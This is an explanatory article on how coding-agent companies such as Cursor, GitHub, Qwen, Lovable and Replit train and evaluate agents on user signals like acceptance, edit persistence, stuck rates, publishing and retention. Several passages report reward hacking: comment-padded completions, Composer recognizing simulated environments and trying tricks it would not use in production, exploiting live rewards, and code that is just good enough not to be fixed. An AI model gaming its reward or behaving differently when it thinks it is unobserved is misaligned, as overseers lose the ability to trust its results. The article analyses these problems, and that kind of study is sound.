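# Commercial conversion signals as training and evaluation targets for coding agents

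## Coding agents and the commercial signals their users leave

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps at a user's request. Companies that sell coding agents can record whether users keep the code, put the app online, start to pay or come back the next month. A commercial signal is a recorded user action that a business values. Some companies train the models inside their agents on these signals, and others use them to choose between versions of an agent.

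A coding agent is a language model with access to tools. The user types a request, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and reads their output until it stops or asks a question. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had opted into logging. More than 45% of the agents' actions were shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and most of those handled files or saved versions of the code.

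An app builder, such as Lovable or Replit Agent, is a coding agent sold with hosting to people who mostly do not read code. DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)* distinguishes app builders from coding tools by where the code is kept. App builders build the app, host it and often run its database, while tools such as Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot work on code that users keep in their own repositories. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on its platform describe their own role as non-technical. Lovable's users see a chat window and a live preview of the app. Lovable engineer Benjamin Verbeek, in the talk *How Lovable self-improves every hour* (2026), presented this layout as a way to build software without looking at code.

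*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, and found that they planned before the agent wrote anything and validated its output. In the survey behind *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking, and they relied more on asking the agent again than on finding the fault themselves. So when a professional keeps an agent's code, there is a fair chance that someone has read it, whereas when a user of an app builder keeps an app, usually someone has only looked at the screen.

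### One project, from first prompt to second month

Suppose Marta (an invented user) owns a boarding kennel for dogs, has never programmed, and wants a page where customers can book a place. She opens an app builder on its free plan and types a paragraph describing the page. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, Verna (2026), Lovable's head of growth, puts the number of new Lovable projects at 1.2 million a week. In a measure like that, Marta's project is counted before the agent has written any code, so an advertisement or a friend's recommendation can raise the count as easily as a better agent can.

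A few minutes later the preview shows a calendar and a booking form. Marta does not comment on them and asks for a price list. In a code editor, the company would get a cleaner signal within seconds from the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that the user accepts. But according to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimized its Copilot assistant for acceptance and then realized that this could favor a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and later retain.

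Marta has no button to accept or reject the result, so the company has to interpret her next message. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) counts it as implicit approval when a user accepts the result and adds a new requirement, and as implicit rejection when a user describes the same requirement again. The team used a language model to label about 536,000 rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Marta moved on without trying the calendar, but a user who had tested it thoroughly and found it sound might have sent the same message.

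That evening she notices that the calendar shows the wrong week. She asks the agent to fix it. The agent says it has, but the calendar is still wrong, so she asks again. The third attempt works. Her session now counts toward the stuck rate, the share of sessions judged to be making no meaningful progress. *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool* (Verbeek, 2026) describes how Lovable measures this rate: a language model checks sessions for repeated requests, complaints, and users who give up on work they would otherwise have continued. The signal is available within minutes or hours. A vague prompt or a request for something the platform does not support can also produce it.

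Verbeek reports that users who get stuck early are four times as likely to leave the platform. It is plausible that getting stuck drives non-coders away, since an engineer can do the blocked step by hand but a non-coder often has to start over or leave. But the fourfold difference is a correlation, and people with over-ambitious projects or little patience would get stuck more often and leave more often whatever the agent did.

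The company can also check edit persistence, which is whether code written by the agent is still in the project after a chosen delay, from minutes to months. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of everything the agents wrote reached a commit, a saved version of the project. Excluding lines that the agent itself overwrote raises the figure to 65.4%. The choice of comparison group can matter far more than this change in definition. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) covers one project in which people or agents later modified 17.2% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision, compared with 93.2% of the human lines. In another project the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, though the 73.3% is based on only 30 lines.

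Code can also persist because nobody looked at it. In what Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of the agent's output, against 55.9% when human and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the code was closer to what users wanted or that users checked it less. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in the vibe-coded commits as in human code, so the higher figure is hard to attribute to quality. Persistence is an even weaker signal for Marta, who never opens the files and so won't delete a bad function.

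There is one, as it happens. The form will accept two bookings for the last free kennel if both arrive in the same second.

Marta publishes on the fourth day. The publish rate is the share of projects that become a live, public or shared app, though some sources count users instead of projects. This signal typically takes hours or days to arrive. Verbeek calls deployment a key metric and a very strong sign that a project has worked all the way through. It can be, but people also publish for other reasons. Marta did so because the summer holidays were a week away, and someone else might only want to see the page on a phone. People who publish may not have paid anything either, since Lovable's free tier lets them build and host an app before they pay, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

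Two weeks later, Marta wants the page to have the kennel's own web address. Lovable offers custom domains only on paid plans, according to All About Cookies' *Lovable Review 2026*. If her builder has the same rule, she subscribes, which raises paid conversion, the share of free users who start to pay. In Asplund's interview *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention in vibe coding*, a former product leader at Replit called the wish to deploy "a proxy for value" because the people who upgraded had built something meaningful. It is reasonable to infer the same about Marta. But the company decides which features require payment, and it could raise conversion by charging for one more without changing the agent.

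Marta comes back a month after her first prompt to change her prices. Retention is the share of users still active, or still paying, after a set time, so a one-month figure takes at least a month to collect. By then, many things besides the agent's quality affect it. Marta's bookings are stored in the builder's database, and the former Replit leader told Asplund that storage and login features made the platform hard to leave, especially for people who had no idea how to host an app elsewhere. Lovable says that activity on its platform also follows the working week and picks up after holidays. Verna attributes most of Lovable's growth to the expansion of its market.

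Habit may be another cause. In *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention*, the analytics company Amplitude sorted users of its own agent, which is not a coding agent, by how well their sessions had gone. The gap was small among established users. Those with clean successes returned at 3 to 5% above the average rate, and those who hit dead ends returned at 1 to 4% below it. A user who stays away may also be satisfied. If the booking page worked, Marta might have no reason to open the builder until next spring.

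No two customers have yet collided over the last kennel, so none of these records would look different if the form had been sound.

### What the signals are meant to stand for

A company that watches such signals may want any of three things. The first is correct software, which does what the user asked and what any competent developer would take for granted, such as refusing a double booking. The second is user satisfaction, or how pleased the user is with the agent and its work. The third is user welfare, or how well the agent serves the user's considered interests over time, including through effects the user does not notice. Marta is satisfied even though her software is not correct, and whether it serves her interests depends on what happens on a busy weekend in August.

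The three can diverge even when the software works. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's code or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so the chatbot users had to write the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on twelve questions about their own code, which students answered mostly from memory. All the students then had to extend their programs with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better on this task, but worse once the researchers controlled for the quality of the code each student started from.

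The students with the agent reported understanding less, but users still preferred agents because they were quick and easy. Correctness and satisfaction rose together, while understanding, which a computer science student has reason to want, fell. This was one small task, and the loss might hardly matter to Marta, who never meant to read any code. Still, if a company had recorded which tool these students would choose again, the results would have favored the agent.

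Satisfaction is hard to capture in a single number. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) separates preference votes, users' remarks during a conversation, and the code they keep, and treats each as covering only part of their experience.

### Rewards, proxies and four uses of a signal

All of these signals are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing one cares about. A company needs them because it cannot measure a user's interests directly from server logs. The Qwen Team considers every automatic check on a coding agent, including tests, to be a proxy too, because people rarely state everything they want and often discover a requirement only when they see it broken. The team adds that training against a proxy widens the gap between the proxy and the intention behind it.

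A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. This score is the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less probable. Because the procedure uses only the scores, after many rounds the model does more of whatever earned reward, whether or not that serves the reward's intended purpose.

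Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, an early version of GitHub's completion model drifted during reinforcement learning toward longer suggestions padded with comments, and the engineers had to add a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

Using a commercial signal as a reward is the most direct of its four uses because the signal changes the model's weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor does this with its Composer model, and that most of the feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. That speed matters because a training loop that had to wait for Marta's second month would be learning from a model that the company had probably replaced.

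A company can also use a signal to choose between versions of its product. In an A/B test, it assigns users at random to two versions and compares their behavior. This rules out many of the rival explanations in Marta's story, because the summer holidays, the advertisements and the growing market affect both groups alike. A difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the versions. GitHub ships a new completion model only if it brings statistically significant improvements with real developers. No weights change during the test, but a company that runs hundreds of tests and keeps the winners also steers its agent toward the signal, though more slowly than by training on it directly.

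Another possible use is routing, which means deciding which model gets which task. Lovable's main agent hands smaller tasks to other agents and uses the model best suited to each, according to Anthropic's *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*. The case study does not include the criteria for choosing a model. A company could choose based on a commercial signal, for instance by sending calendar repairs to whichever model leaves the fewest users stuck.

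The fourth use is business reporting. Sacra estimates that Lovable's annualized revenue reached $600 million by September 2026, up from $250 million at the end of 2025. Investors have good reason to want that number, but it is weak evidence of whether the apps got better, because there is no revenue figure for a second version of the agent to compare it with. Comparisons within a report can also mislead. In its guide to interpreting Copilot metrics, GitHub warns customers that the engaged and passive users it compares are different populations, and that seniority or project complexity may explain the gap as well as Copilot does.

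Even in the cleanest of these uses, a rising signal doesn't show what has improved. Suppose Marta's app builder tests a new version of its agent on a random half of its users, and the publish rate in that half goes up. More of the calendars may work. But people who would have hesitated could also be going ahead because the previews look more finished, or because the agent has stopped mentioning its doubts about double bookings. The test would record the same gain in each case.

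## The case for training on what users do with the code

Engineers who train models on these records acknowledge that the records are ambiguous. They argue that the person who asked for the code knows what it was for, that no simulated task can reproduce that person, and that enough ambiguous reactions together provide a usable training signal. The fullest versions of this argument come from Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models. Both have trained models this way.

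### From Copilot to Cursor Tab

Early versions of Copilot only suggested code completions, which developers accepted or ignored. GitHub's researchers wanted to know which recorded action best tracked how productive developers felt. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses with the same developers' usage records and averaged each developer's agreement with 12 statements into one productivity score. Acceptance rate predicted this score better than anything else they recorded, but the correlation was weak (0.24), accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that acceptance rate was adequate for coarse monitoring but that finer questions needed other methods.

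GitHub has since added retained code to its targets, and it reports that a later Copilot model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%.

In September 2025 Cursor announced a new model for Tab, its code completion feature, trained directly on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often the developer's next action can't be predicted from the code, so any suggestion would be a distraction. Copilot had handled this with a separate filter, a small statistical model that scored each situation on 11 features and suppressed the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the completion model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

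A simple reward can teach it that. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, the model's average reward for showing it is 0.15. At a 10% chance, the average is -0.15, so showing nothing is better because the reward is 0. With enough training, the model stops making suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted, even though no one wrote a rule for when to withhold them.

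The penalty for rejection is essential. If accepted suggestions earned 1 and everything else earned 0, showing a suggestion could never lower the reward, and the model would learn to interrupt at every keystroke. If Cursor rewarded the acceptance rate alone, the model could score best by offering only suggestions that were almost certain to be accepted, such as a closing bracket. The 25% threshold falls between these extremes and reflects a judgment about users' attention, that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless interruptions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

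The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. If the old model's acceptance rate was 25%, users would have accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. In the same situations, they would have accepted 25 of the new model's suggestions and rejected 54. Nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions that users rejected. This is good evidence that users' reactions can train a model to withhold unwanted suggestions, but it doesn't show whether the code they accepted was any better.

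### What a simulation leaves out

Because a coding agent has to do more than finish a line of code, companies usually train it on simulated work. They give the model a copy of a codebase and a written task, then score the result automatically. Jackson and colleagues, the Cursor engineers who described the training of Composer, say that this has worked very well because a computer is easy to simulate. It is harder to simulate the user, who reads the agent's work, changes direction and decides what happens next. Engineers can have another language model play the user, but then the agent learns to suit that model, including its mistakes.

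Simulated tasks tend to give more detail than people do in real requests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares CursorBench, an internal test set that the Cursor Research Team built from its own engineers' sessions, with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The median CursorBench task description has 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public sets. Yet the CursorBench tasks need far larger changes, with a median of 181 lines against 7 to 10 in two widely used public sets. In one CursorBench task, the user says only that a job reported failure after it had succeeded, points to a file and asks the model to look at the logs. A model trained on complete specifications has had little practice at guessing what such a message leaves out.

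In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that to score training tasks automatically, researchers rewrite them to fit the scoring program, drop those that don't fit, or score only some of what matters. The team therefore treats the user as the best available judge of open-ended work, since the user set the task and cares whether the agent has finished it.

Models can also learn to recognize a simulation and behave differently in it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said that the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks that it would not use in production. Training with real users leaves no fake environment to detect. Jackson and colleagues add that cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, whereas people who need working code will object. Real use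 is only a partial safeguard, however, because Composer also found ways to exploit its live rewards, and the engineers had to correct the scoring.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Jackson and colleagues call their method real-time reinforcement learning. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor deploys a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights, to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.
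2. The editor records how these users respond. One cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.
3. Cursor's data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training procedure calculates from the rewards how to change all the weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
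6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day. Because of the fifth step, an update that pleased users but broke the model's ability to solve CursorBench tasks would not ship.

The hurry has a mathematical reason, which the engineers behind Tab explain. Their form of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, rests on the rule

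∇J = E[R × ∇ log π].

Here J is the average reward, R is the reward for one output, and π is the probability that the model gave to that output. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. E is an average over the model's own outputs, so the rule holds only for on-policy data, meaning data that came from the model about to be changed. After a single update the old data are no longer on-policy, and engineers can get fresh data only by deploying the new model to users. For Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain took between an hour and a half and two hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect the next batch.

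Stale data slow the work down and also make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Suppose users complain that a checkpoint's explanations are too short, and the next update lengthens them. If the engineers kept training on the old complaints, each further update would lengthen the explanations again, because the old data include no users who found the new explanations too long. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as a reason for staying on-policy.

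Even fresh data are noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, said in the interview with Sequoia Capital that a model in a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. The task is identical each time, so any difference in score comes from what the model did. A real user makes a request once and sees one answer. If the user is annoyed, the answer may have been bad, the task may have been impossible, or the user may already have been annoyed. Cursor reduces this noise by using very large batches, in which causes unrelated to the answer's quality tend to cancel out.

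A company needs a great many users to train this way. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source training project RLinf, describes a reproduction of the Tab method that included a way to collect acceptances and rejections from an editor. The project had too few users to supply them, so a language model graded the suggestions instead. The small model's average grade rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model about 20 times its size that had not been trained this way. But the same kind of judge had guided the training, so it is unclear whether developers would have agreed with the grades.

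Cursor has not explained how it turns users' responses into rewards. Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output, and would not describe the reward signal used for Composer 2. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures from Cursor's A/B tests that give some idea of how it might do this. The first is the Keep Rate, Cursor's version of edit persistence, which it measures after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to read the user's next message for signs of success or failure. Heule and Katz regard moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure.

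Jackson and colleagues report three improvements for Composer 1.5 from A/B testing. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the time users wait for the model) fell by 10.3%.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the post does not give the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or the starting levels. It also does not say how long an edit had to stay to count as persisting. If the percentages are relative, and one reply in five expressed dissatisfaction before, the share would have dropped from 20% to 19.4%, or about one fewer complaint in every 160 replies. That would be a lot of complaints across Cursor's traffic, but hardly any individual user would notice the difference.

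The three results may not be independent either. People dislike waiting, so some of the drop in dissatisfied messages could come from faster responses rather than better code. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes. If that part resembles the persistence measure in the test, the test mostly confirms that training raised the number it was meant to raise. An outside measure, such as the rate of bugs in the edited files, would be better evidence of the code's quality.

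Cursor gives live training a supporting role. Cassano pointed out that a new model cannot start with it, because people will not use a bad agent and so will not produce any feedback. Cursor first trained Composer 2 on large numbers of simulated sessions. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, including some in which the model rebuilds a deleted feature and automated tests determine the reward. Cursor says it still uses training on live interactions to improve Composer. In the interview, Dzhulgakov called this training the cherry on top, and Cassano hoped it would play a larger role.

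Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer jobs, users will check in only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer. They also expect the feedback to be clearer, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### How the Qwen Team learns from old conversations

The Qwen Team's method learns directly from users' reactions, using 125,528 logged sessions between the senior engineers and their coding assistant, and needs no live loop. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team rejected the alternative of training a second model to predict those reactions and score as many attempts as training requires, arguing that such a model would compress many different intentions into one fixed proxy, which a stronger agent would learn to exploit.

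The labeler is a language model that sorts the engineers' replies into positive, negative and neutral. It must cite the engineer's words as evidence and lean toward neutral when in doubt. A separate field records whether the engineer's verdict was fair. If an engineer blames the assistant for a file that another program has locked, the reply is negative but unfair, and the team can discard it or give it less weight.

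The Qwen Team's labeling instructions are stricter than Cursor's practice in a common case, when a user moves on to the next feature. Heule and Katz treat this as strong evidence of success. The Qwen Team's labeler marks the message neutral unless the user clearly accepts the previous result or builds on it, because a new request doesn't show that anyone has looked at that result. When Marta saw her calendar and asked for a price list, Cursor would have counted a success, while the Qwen Team would have marked her message neutral. The Qwen Team's reading is better here because she hadn't tried the calendar. Its rule is also one reason so few replies were labeled positive, which leaves very little praise to learn from.

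Complaints are more common and more specific. The labeler was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative replies, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. It attributed 56.6% of the complaints to faulty execution and 21.1% to misunderstanding. On average, 60.8% of rounds were negative in sessions that failed overall, compared with 7.6% in successful ones, so the labels are at least consistent with each other.

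The team then compared three ways of training on the conversations. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate everything the assistant wrote, good or bad. The second does the same but gives slightly more weight to text that users liked (1.2) and slightly less to text that they disliked (0.8). Averaged over three benchmarks, the model solved 41.8% of tasks with plain imitation and 44.4% with the mild reweighting. Leaving out the disliked text altogether lowered the score to 37.2%, apparently because answers that users disliked still contain a good deal of competent code.

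The third method, Span-KTO, trains the model away from bad answers, whereas reweighting can only make the model imitate them less. A span is everything the assistant did in response to one request. For each span, the method computes r, the logarithm of the ratio between the span's probability under the new model and its probability under a frozen copy of the original. It then compares r with z, a running average of r over recent spans. A liked span adds −σ(β(r − z)) to the loss, which training minimizes, and a disliked span adds −σ(−β(r − z)). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how steep it is. Lowering the loss therefore makes liked spans more probable and disliked spans less probable. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a span whose r is already far from z has little further effect. The model still learns to imitate neutral text.

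Span-KTO came first on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check the model's repairs of real bugs, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. On a multilingual version of the same benchmark, the gain was 7.8 points. The largest gain was 13.3 points on Aone-bench, from 14.8% to 28.1%. The paper's introduction calls all five benchmarks internal, but its description of the experiments applies the word only to Aone-bench. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software around it, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, barely above the 67.0% for simple reweighting.

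These results support the view better than Cursor's do. The baseline model imitated the logged answers regardless of what users thought of them, so the difference comes from using the reactions. The model also improved on SWE-bench, which scores code by running tests, so users' moods could not affect the result. What engineers say about code evidently carries information about whether it works. Even on tasks the model failed to solve, a judging model rated its behavior 34.5% better for efficiency and 26.5% better for communication.

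All of this feedback came from senior engineers, though, who can run the code and identify what is wrong with it. The team also describes present uses of feedback as largely "passive and offline". It mined old conversations and did not let the model respond to new ones, so its results provide little evidence about what happens when a model trains on users' reactions for months.

The labeling instructions also warn that praise can be mistaken. In one example, the assistant writes a recursive function with no stopping condition, and the user glances at the first line and says it looks fine. The labeler must record the reply as positive but unreasonable, a "dangerous sample" that the team must not use as a good example. Overall, the labeler judged 98.9% of users' verdicts reasonable, but it saw summaries in place of the full tool calls, so it could easily have missed a fault inside an edited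 file. To find such samples reliably, it would have to check the code itself, and automatic checking has limits that user feedback was supposed to make up for.

### Accepting code because fixing it is more work

Users may also keep code they know is flawed. If a clumsy edit would take ten minutes to repair and seems likely to cause only two minutes of trouble later, leaving it alone is sensible, and the company records an acceptance. More data will not solve this, because averaging over many users cancels out random variation, such as one user's bad morning, but not a habit that most users share. A model trained on acceptance could learn to write code that is just good enough not to be worth correcting.

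Edit persistence partly solves this problem because the flaw has time to show before the code is checked. A developer who accepted a function to keep working may rewrite it that afternoon when it fails on real data. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues recorded whether accepted suggestions were still in place after 30 seconds and at intervals up to ten minutes. They reasoned that a wrong suggestion wastes the developer's time twice, first in reviewing it and then in deleting it.

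All their persistence measures tracked perceived productivity less well than acceptance did, and longer intervals generally did worse than shorter ones. They suggest that a suggestion eventually becomes part of the code, so later changes no longer reflect on Copilot. Developers also delete good code when their plans change. But the finding is weaker evidence against persistence than it seems. The longest interval, ten minutes, is too short for most bugs to appear. Perceived productivity is also a flawed standard, because someone who keeps mediocre code to save effort may well feel productive.

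A longer interval would help with faults that become troublesome enough to fix, but not with those that remain easier to tolerate than to repair. Other code may come to depend on the flawed part, making it even harder to repair, and persistence then rises because the code is hard to change rather than because it is good.

Coding agents make faults easier to correct. Fixing a Copilot suggestion in 2022 meant typing the correction, whereas fixing an agent's code can take one more sentence of instruction. Users therefore have less reason to put up with a fault they have noticed, and Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups would pick up many of these requests. The two measures work better together than alone because they cover both users who complain and users who rewrite the code without complaining. Neither detects users who notice a flaw but leave it, or those who never notice it.

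Review by a second person is a stricter test. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study of 567 pull requests written with the coding agent Claude Code. Project maintainers, who review such proposed changes before merging them, accepted 83.8%. It was then still "an open empirical question" whether such high acceptance goes along with lasting quality or whether small defects build up over months. Cursor could test part of this by having engineers review a random sample of the edits that persisted under each version of Composer, without telling them which version wrote each edit. If the extra 2.28% were mostly code that users had put up with, the reviewers would find more faults in the new version's sample than in the old one's.

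## The case for judging app builders by publishing, retention and payment

Edit persistence is of little use to a company whose customers never open the files, so companies that sell app builders look at what happens to the whole app. They reason that someone who cannot read code wants a finished app and has no preferences about the code itself. On this view, if that person publishes the app, no problem along the way was bad enough to stop the project. Because people stop paying for products that fail them, a customer who comes back and keeps paying must be finding the app useful.

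Finishing a project depends more on the agent when the user can't code, because non-coders can't do a blocked step by hand. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. An engineer who repairs the occasional failure finishes almost every project, while a non-coder who can't repair anything finishes about 67% of them (0.98^20). If the agent improved to 99% per step, the non-coder would finish 82%, and the engineer would hardly notice the change. The effect would be smaller in practice because real users can ask the agent to try again, but the share of projects finished is still a sensitive measure of what matters to people like Marta.

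The claim about retention also has some support. The former Replit leader told Asplund that people who typed a request and never got a working result were far less likely to stay. In Sacra's *Agent robustness determines user retention*, a Replit interviewee says users typically leave when they try something unusual that the agent does not handle well. Both are recollections without figures, but they fit Lovable's own data.

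### Lovable's library of solved problems

Lovable has published the most detailed account of how an app builder can act on these signals. The process starts with language models that judge whether a session is stuck. Lovable calibrated these models on conversations that people had labeled, and rechecks them whenever it changes their instructions or the underlying model. Verbeek says the models agree with the human labels well enough for the results to be mostly real signal, but gives no agreement rate.

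Lovable's problems with other judges are a reason to measure publishing, retention and payment. Lovable's *The model picker is a dead end* (2026) describes a comparison of models in which one judge ranked a hollow build near the top and another gave opposite scores to nearly identical builds. Lovable recalibrated the first judge and dropped the second.

One of Verbeek's examples shows what the stuck judges detect. A user complained that a website lagged while scrolling, which did not count as being stuck because it was a new task. The agent changed the animations, and the user replied that the site was now jumpy as well as laggy, which did count. Several attempts later, the agent found and fixed the cause, color gradients on the text over the animation, and the session's status went back to normal.

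Lovable wants the next user to skip the failed attempts. It groups similar problems, finds the messages where a stuck session recovered, and has another agent work out what information, given at the start, would have led the main agent straight to the solution. Without the grouping, the library would fill up with near-duplicate entries that each fit a single prompt. According to the talk, another agent usually tested each proposed entry against the group's cases, but Verbeek later wrote that a person reviews every new entry.

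Each entry has a description, which determines when the system retrieves it, and the advice itself. One entry covers apps that accidentally contain two copies of React, a widely used library for building web pages. Its description lists the symptoms, such as a blank screen, and its advice gives the setting that forces a single copy.

When a user sends a message, a small model checks the recent conversation for signs that the user is stuck. If it finds any, a second step picks the most relevant entries, and a third condenses them into a short note that the main agent reads before it answers. If nothing matches, the agent proceeds as usual. Lovable can therefore change the agent's behavior within hours by changing only the model's input text, not any weights.

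The system also withholds advice at random, sending a blank in a small sample of the sessions where an entry applies. Lovable compares how the two groups of projects turn out, effectively running a separate A/B test for each entry. It removes entries that do little or nothing to improve project success or the stuck rate.

This has to continue permanently because good advice goes out of date. Verbeek reports that as software packages changed, the first version of the library filled up with stale answers and the agent began inserting outdated solutions. Each new language model also makes different mistakes from the last, so some entries become unnecessary when the model changes.

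This is a good design, and it gives much better evidence than the correlation between getting stuck and leaving. But the library can hold only problems that some user noticed and some session solved. Nobody has complained about Marta's double bookings, so no judge would flag her session and no entry would result. If an engineer wrote an entry anyway, telling the agent to lock a booking slot while a customer is paying for it, the forms would be more reliable, but users would get stuck and publish about as often as before. If Lovable defines project success as publishing, its own rule would then remove the entry for having no effect.

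Lovable lets the agent send its engineers complaints about problems that no session has solved. An early complaint revealed that a file-copying tool failed on names containing certain special characters, a bug that had been in the code for months. About a fifth of the complaints justify a change to the software, and Lovable merges roughly ten such fixes a day. The complaints don't depend on what the user notices, but the agent has to be obstructed by something before it complains, and nothing obstructed the agent that wrote Marta's form.

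### How much the library helped

According to Verbeek, an early version of the library reduced stuck rates by 5% and raised the publish rate by 2%. He doesn't give starting levels or a margin of error, or say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Neither of his accounts includes the number of sessions behind these figures.

The two readings give very different results. If 20% of sessions were stuck before, a relative reduction of 5% brings that to 19%, while a reduction of five percentage points brings it to 15%. Lovable users were creating about 200,000 projects a day at the time. If 10% of those were published, a relative gain of 2% would mean 400 more published apps a day, and a gain of two percentage points would mean 4,000. The wording suggests relative changes, which are also the smaller ones.

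Changes of that size would barely show up in retention, even if getting stuck does cause people to leave. By Verbeek's figure, users who get stuck early are four times as likely to leave, so if 10% of the other users leave, 40% of the stuck users do. Reducing the share of users who get stuck from 20% to 19% would then lower the share of all users who leave from 16% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%) to 15.7%. Lovable would have to detect that drop of 0.3 percentage points a month or more after the change.

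That explains why Lovable judges library entries by the stuck rate and project success, which respond sooner. But it also means the link from the library to retention rests on the fourfold correlation. Lovable could test this link with data it already has by checking whether owners of projects that got a blank left more often than owners of projects that got the advice.

### Replit's three layers

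Replit described its system in a post of June 23, 2026. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) condenses the post to a paragraph, and ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) covers it at length. Replit assumes that every measure has gaps, so it combines three in the hope that their gaps will not overlap.

The first layer is ViBench, a benchmark that checks whether an app built from a written description does what the description asked. The second is A/B testing, which Replit uses for most changes that affect the agent, including new instructions, new tools and a switch to a different model. It records whether users continue, what their sessions cost, how they feel about the results and whether they ship anything. Replit added this layer after some updates that had looked promising in controlled tests made real users' behavior worse.

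ZenML's account acknowledges that these numbers are hard to interpret. A longer run may mean the agent is doing more useful work or repeating steps without progress, and a cheaper session may mean it has become more efficient or has stopped doing something valuable. An average doesn't show which happened, so Replit examines the sessions themselves in its third layer.

That layer is a system called Telescope. For each session, it collects the user's messages, the agent's replies and actions, and any errors, then writes a short summary of what went wrong. It converts each summary into a list of numbers so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then finds large groups of similar summaries, so nobody has to decide in advance which kinds of failure to look for.

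In one case, Telescope found a small but growing cluster of sessions in which the setup of the agent's working environment was silently getting worse. The overall averages had not shown the problem. Replit's automated system analyzed the affected sessions, wrote a fix and a test for it, and ran the benchmark to check that ordinary cases still worked. Engineers approved the change and released it the same day, and sentiment among the affected users recovered.

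As in that case, agents do most of the searching. They read the logs, form hypotheses, write candidate fixes and recommend whether to ship, revise or drop each one. Engineers choose which failures deserve attention, decide what the evaluations should contain and approve every launch. ZenML warns that if an evaluation rewards the wrong behavior, the automated loop will optimize for that behavior. *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (Catasta and Moran, 2026) advertises gains that compound overnight, so an engineer may start the day with many proposals that already have evidence attached. Human approval is a real safeguard against bad launches, but mostly for the kinds of problems that the evidence covers.

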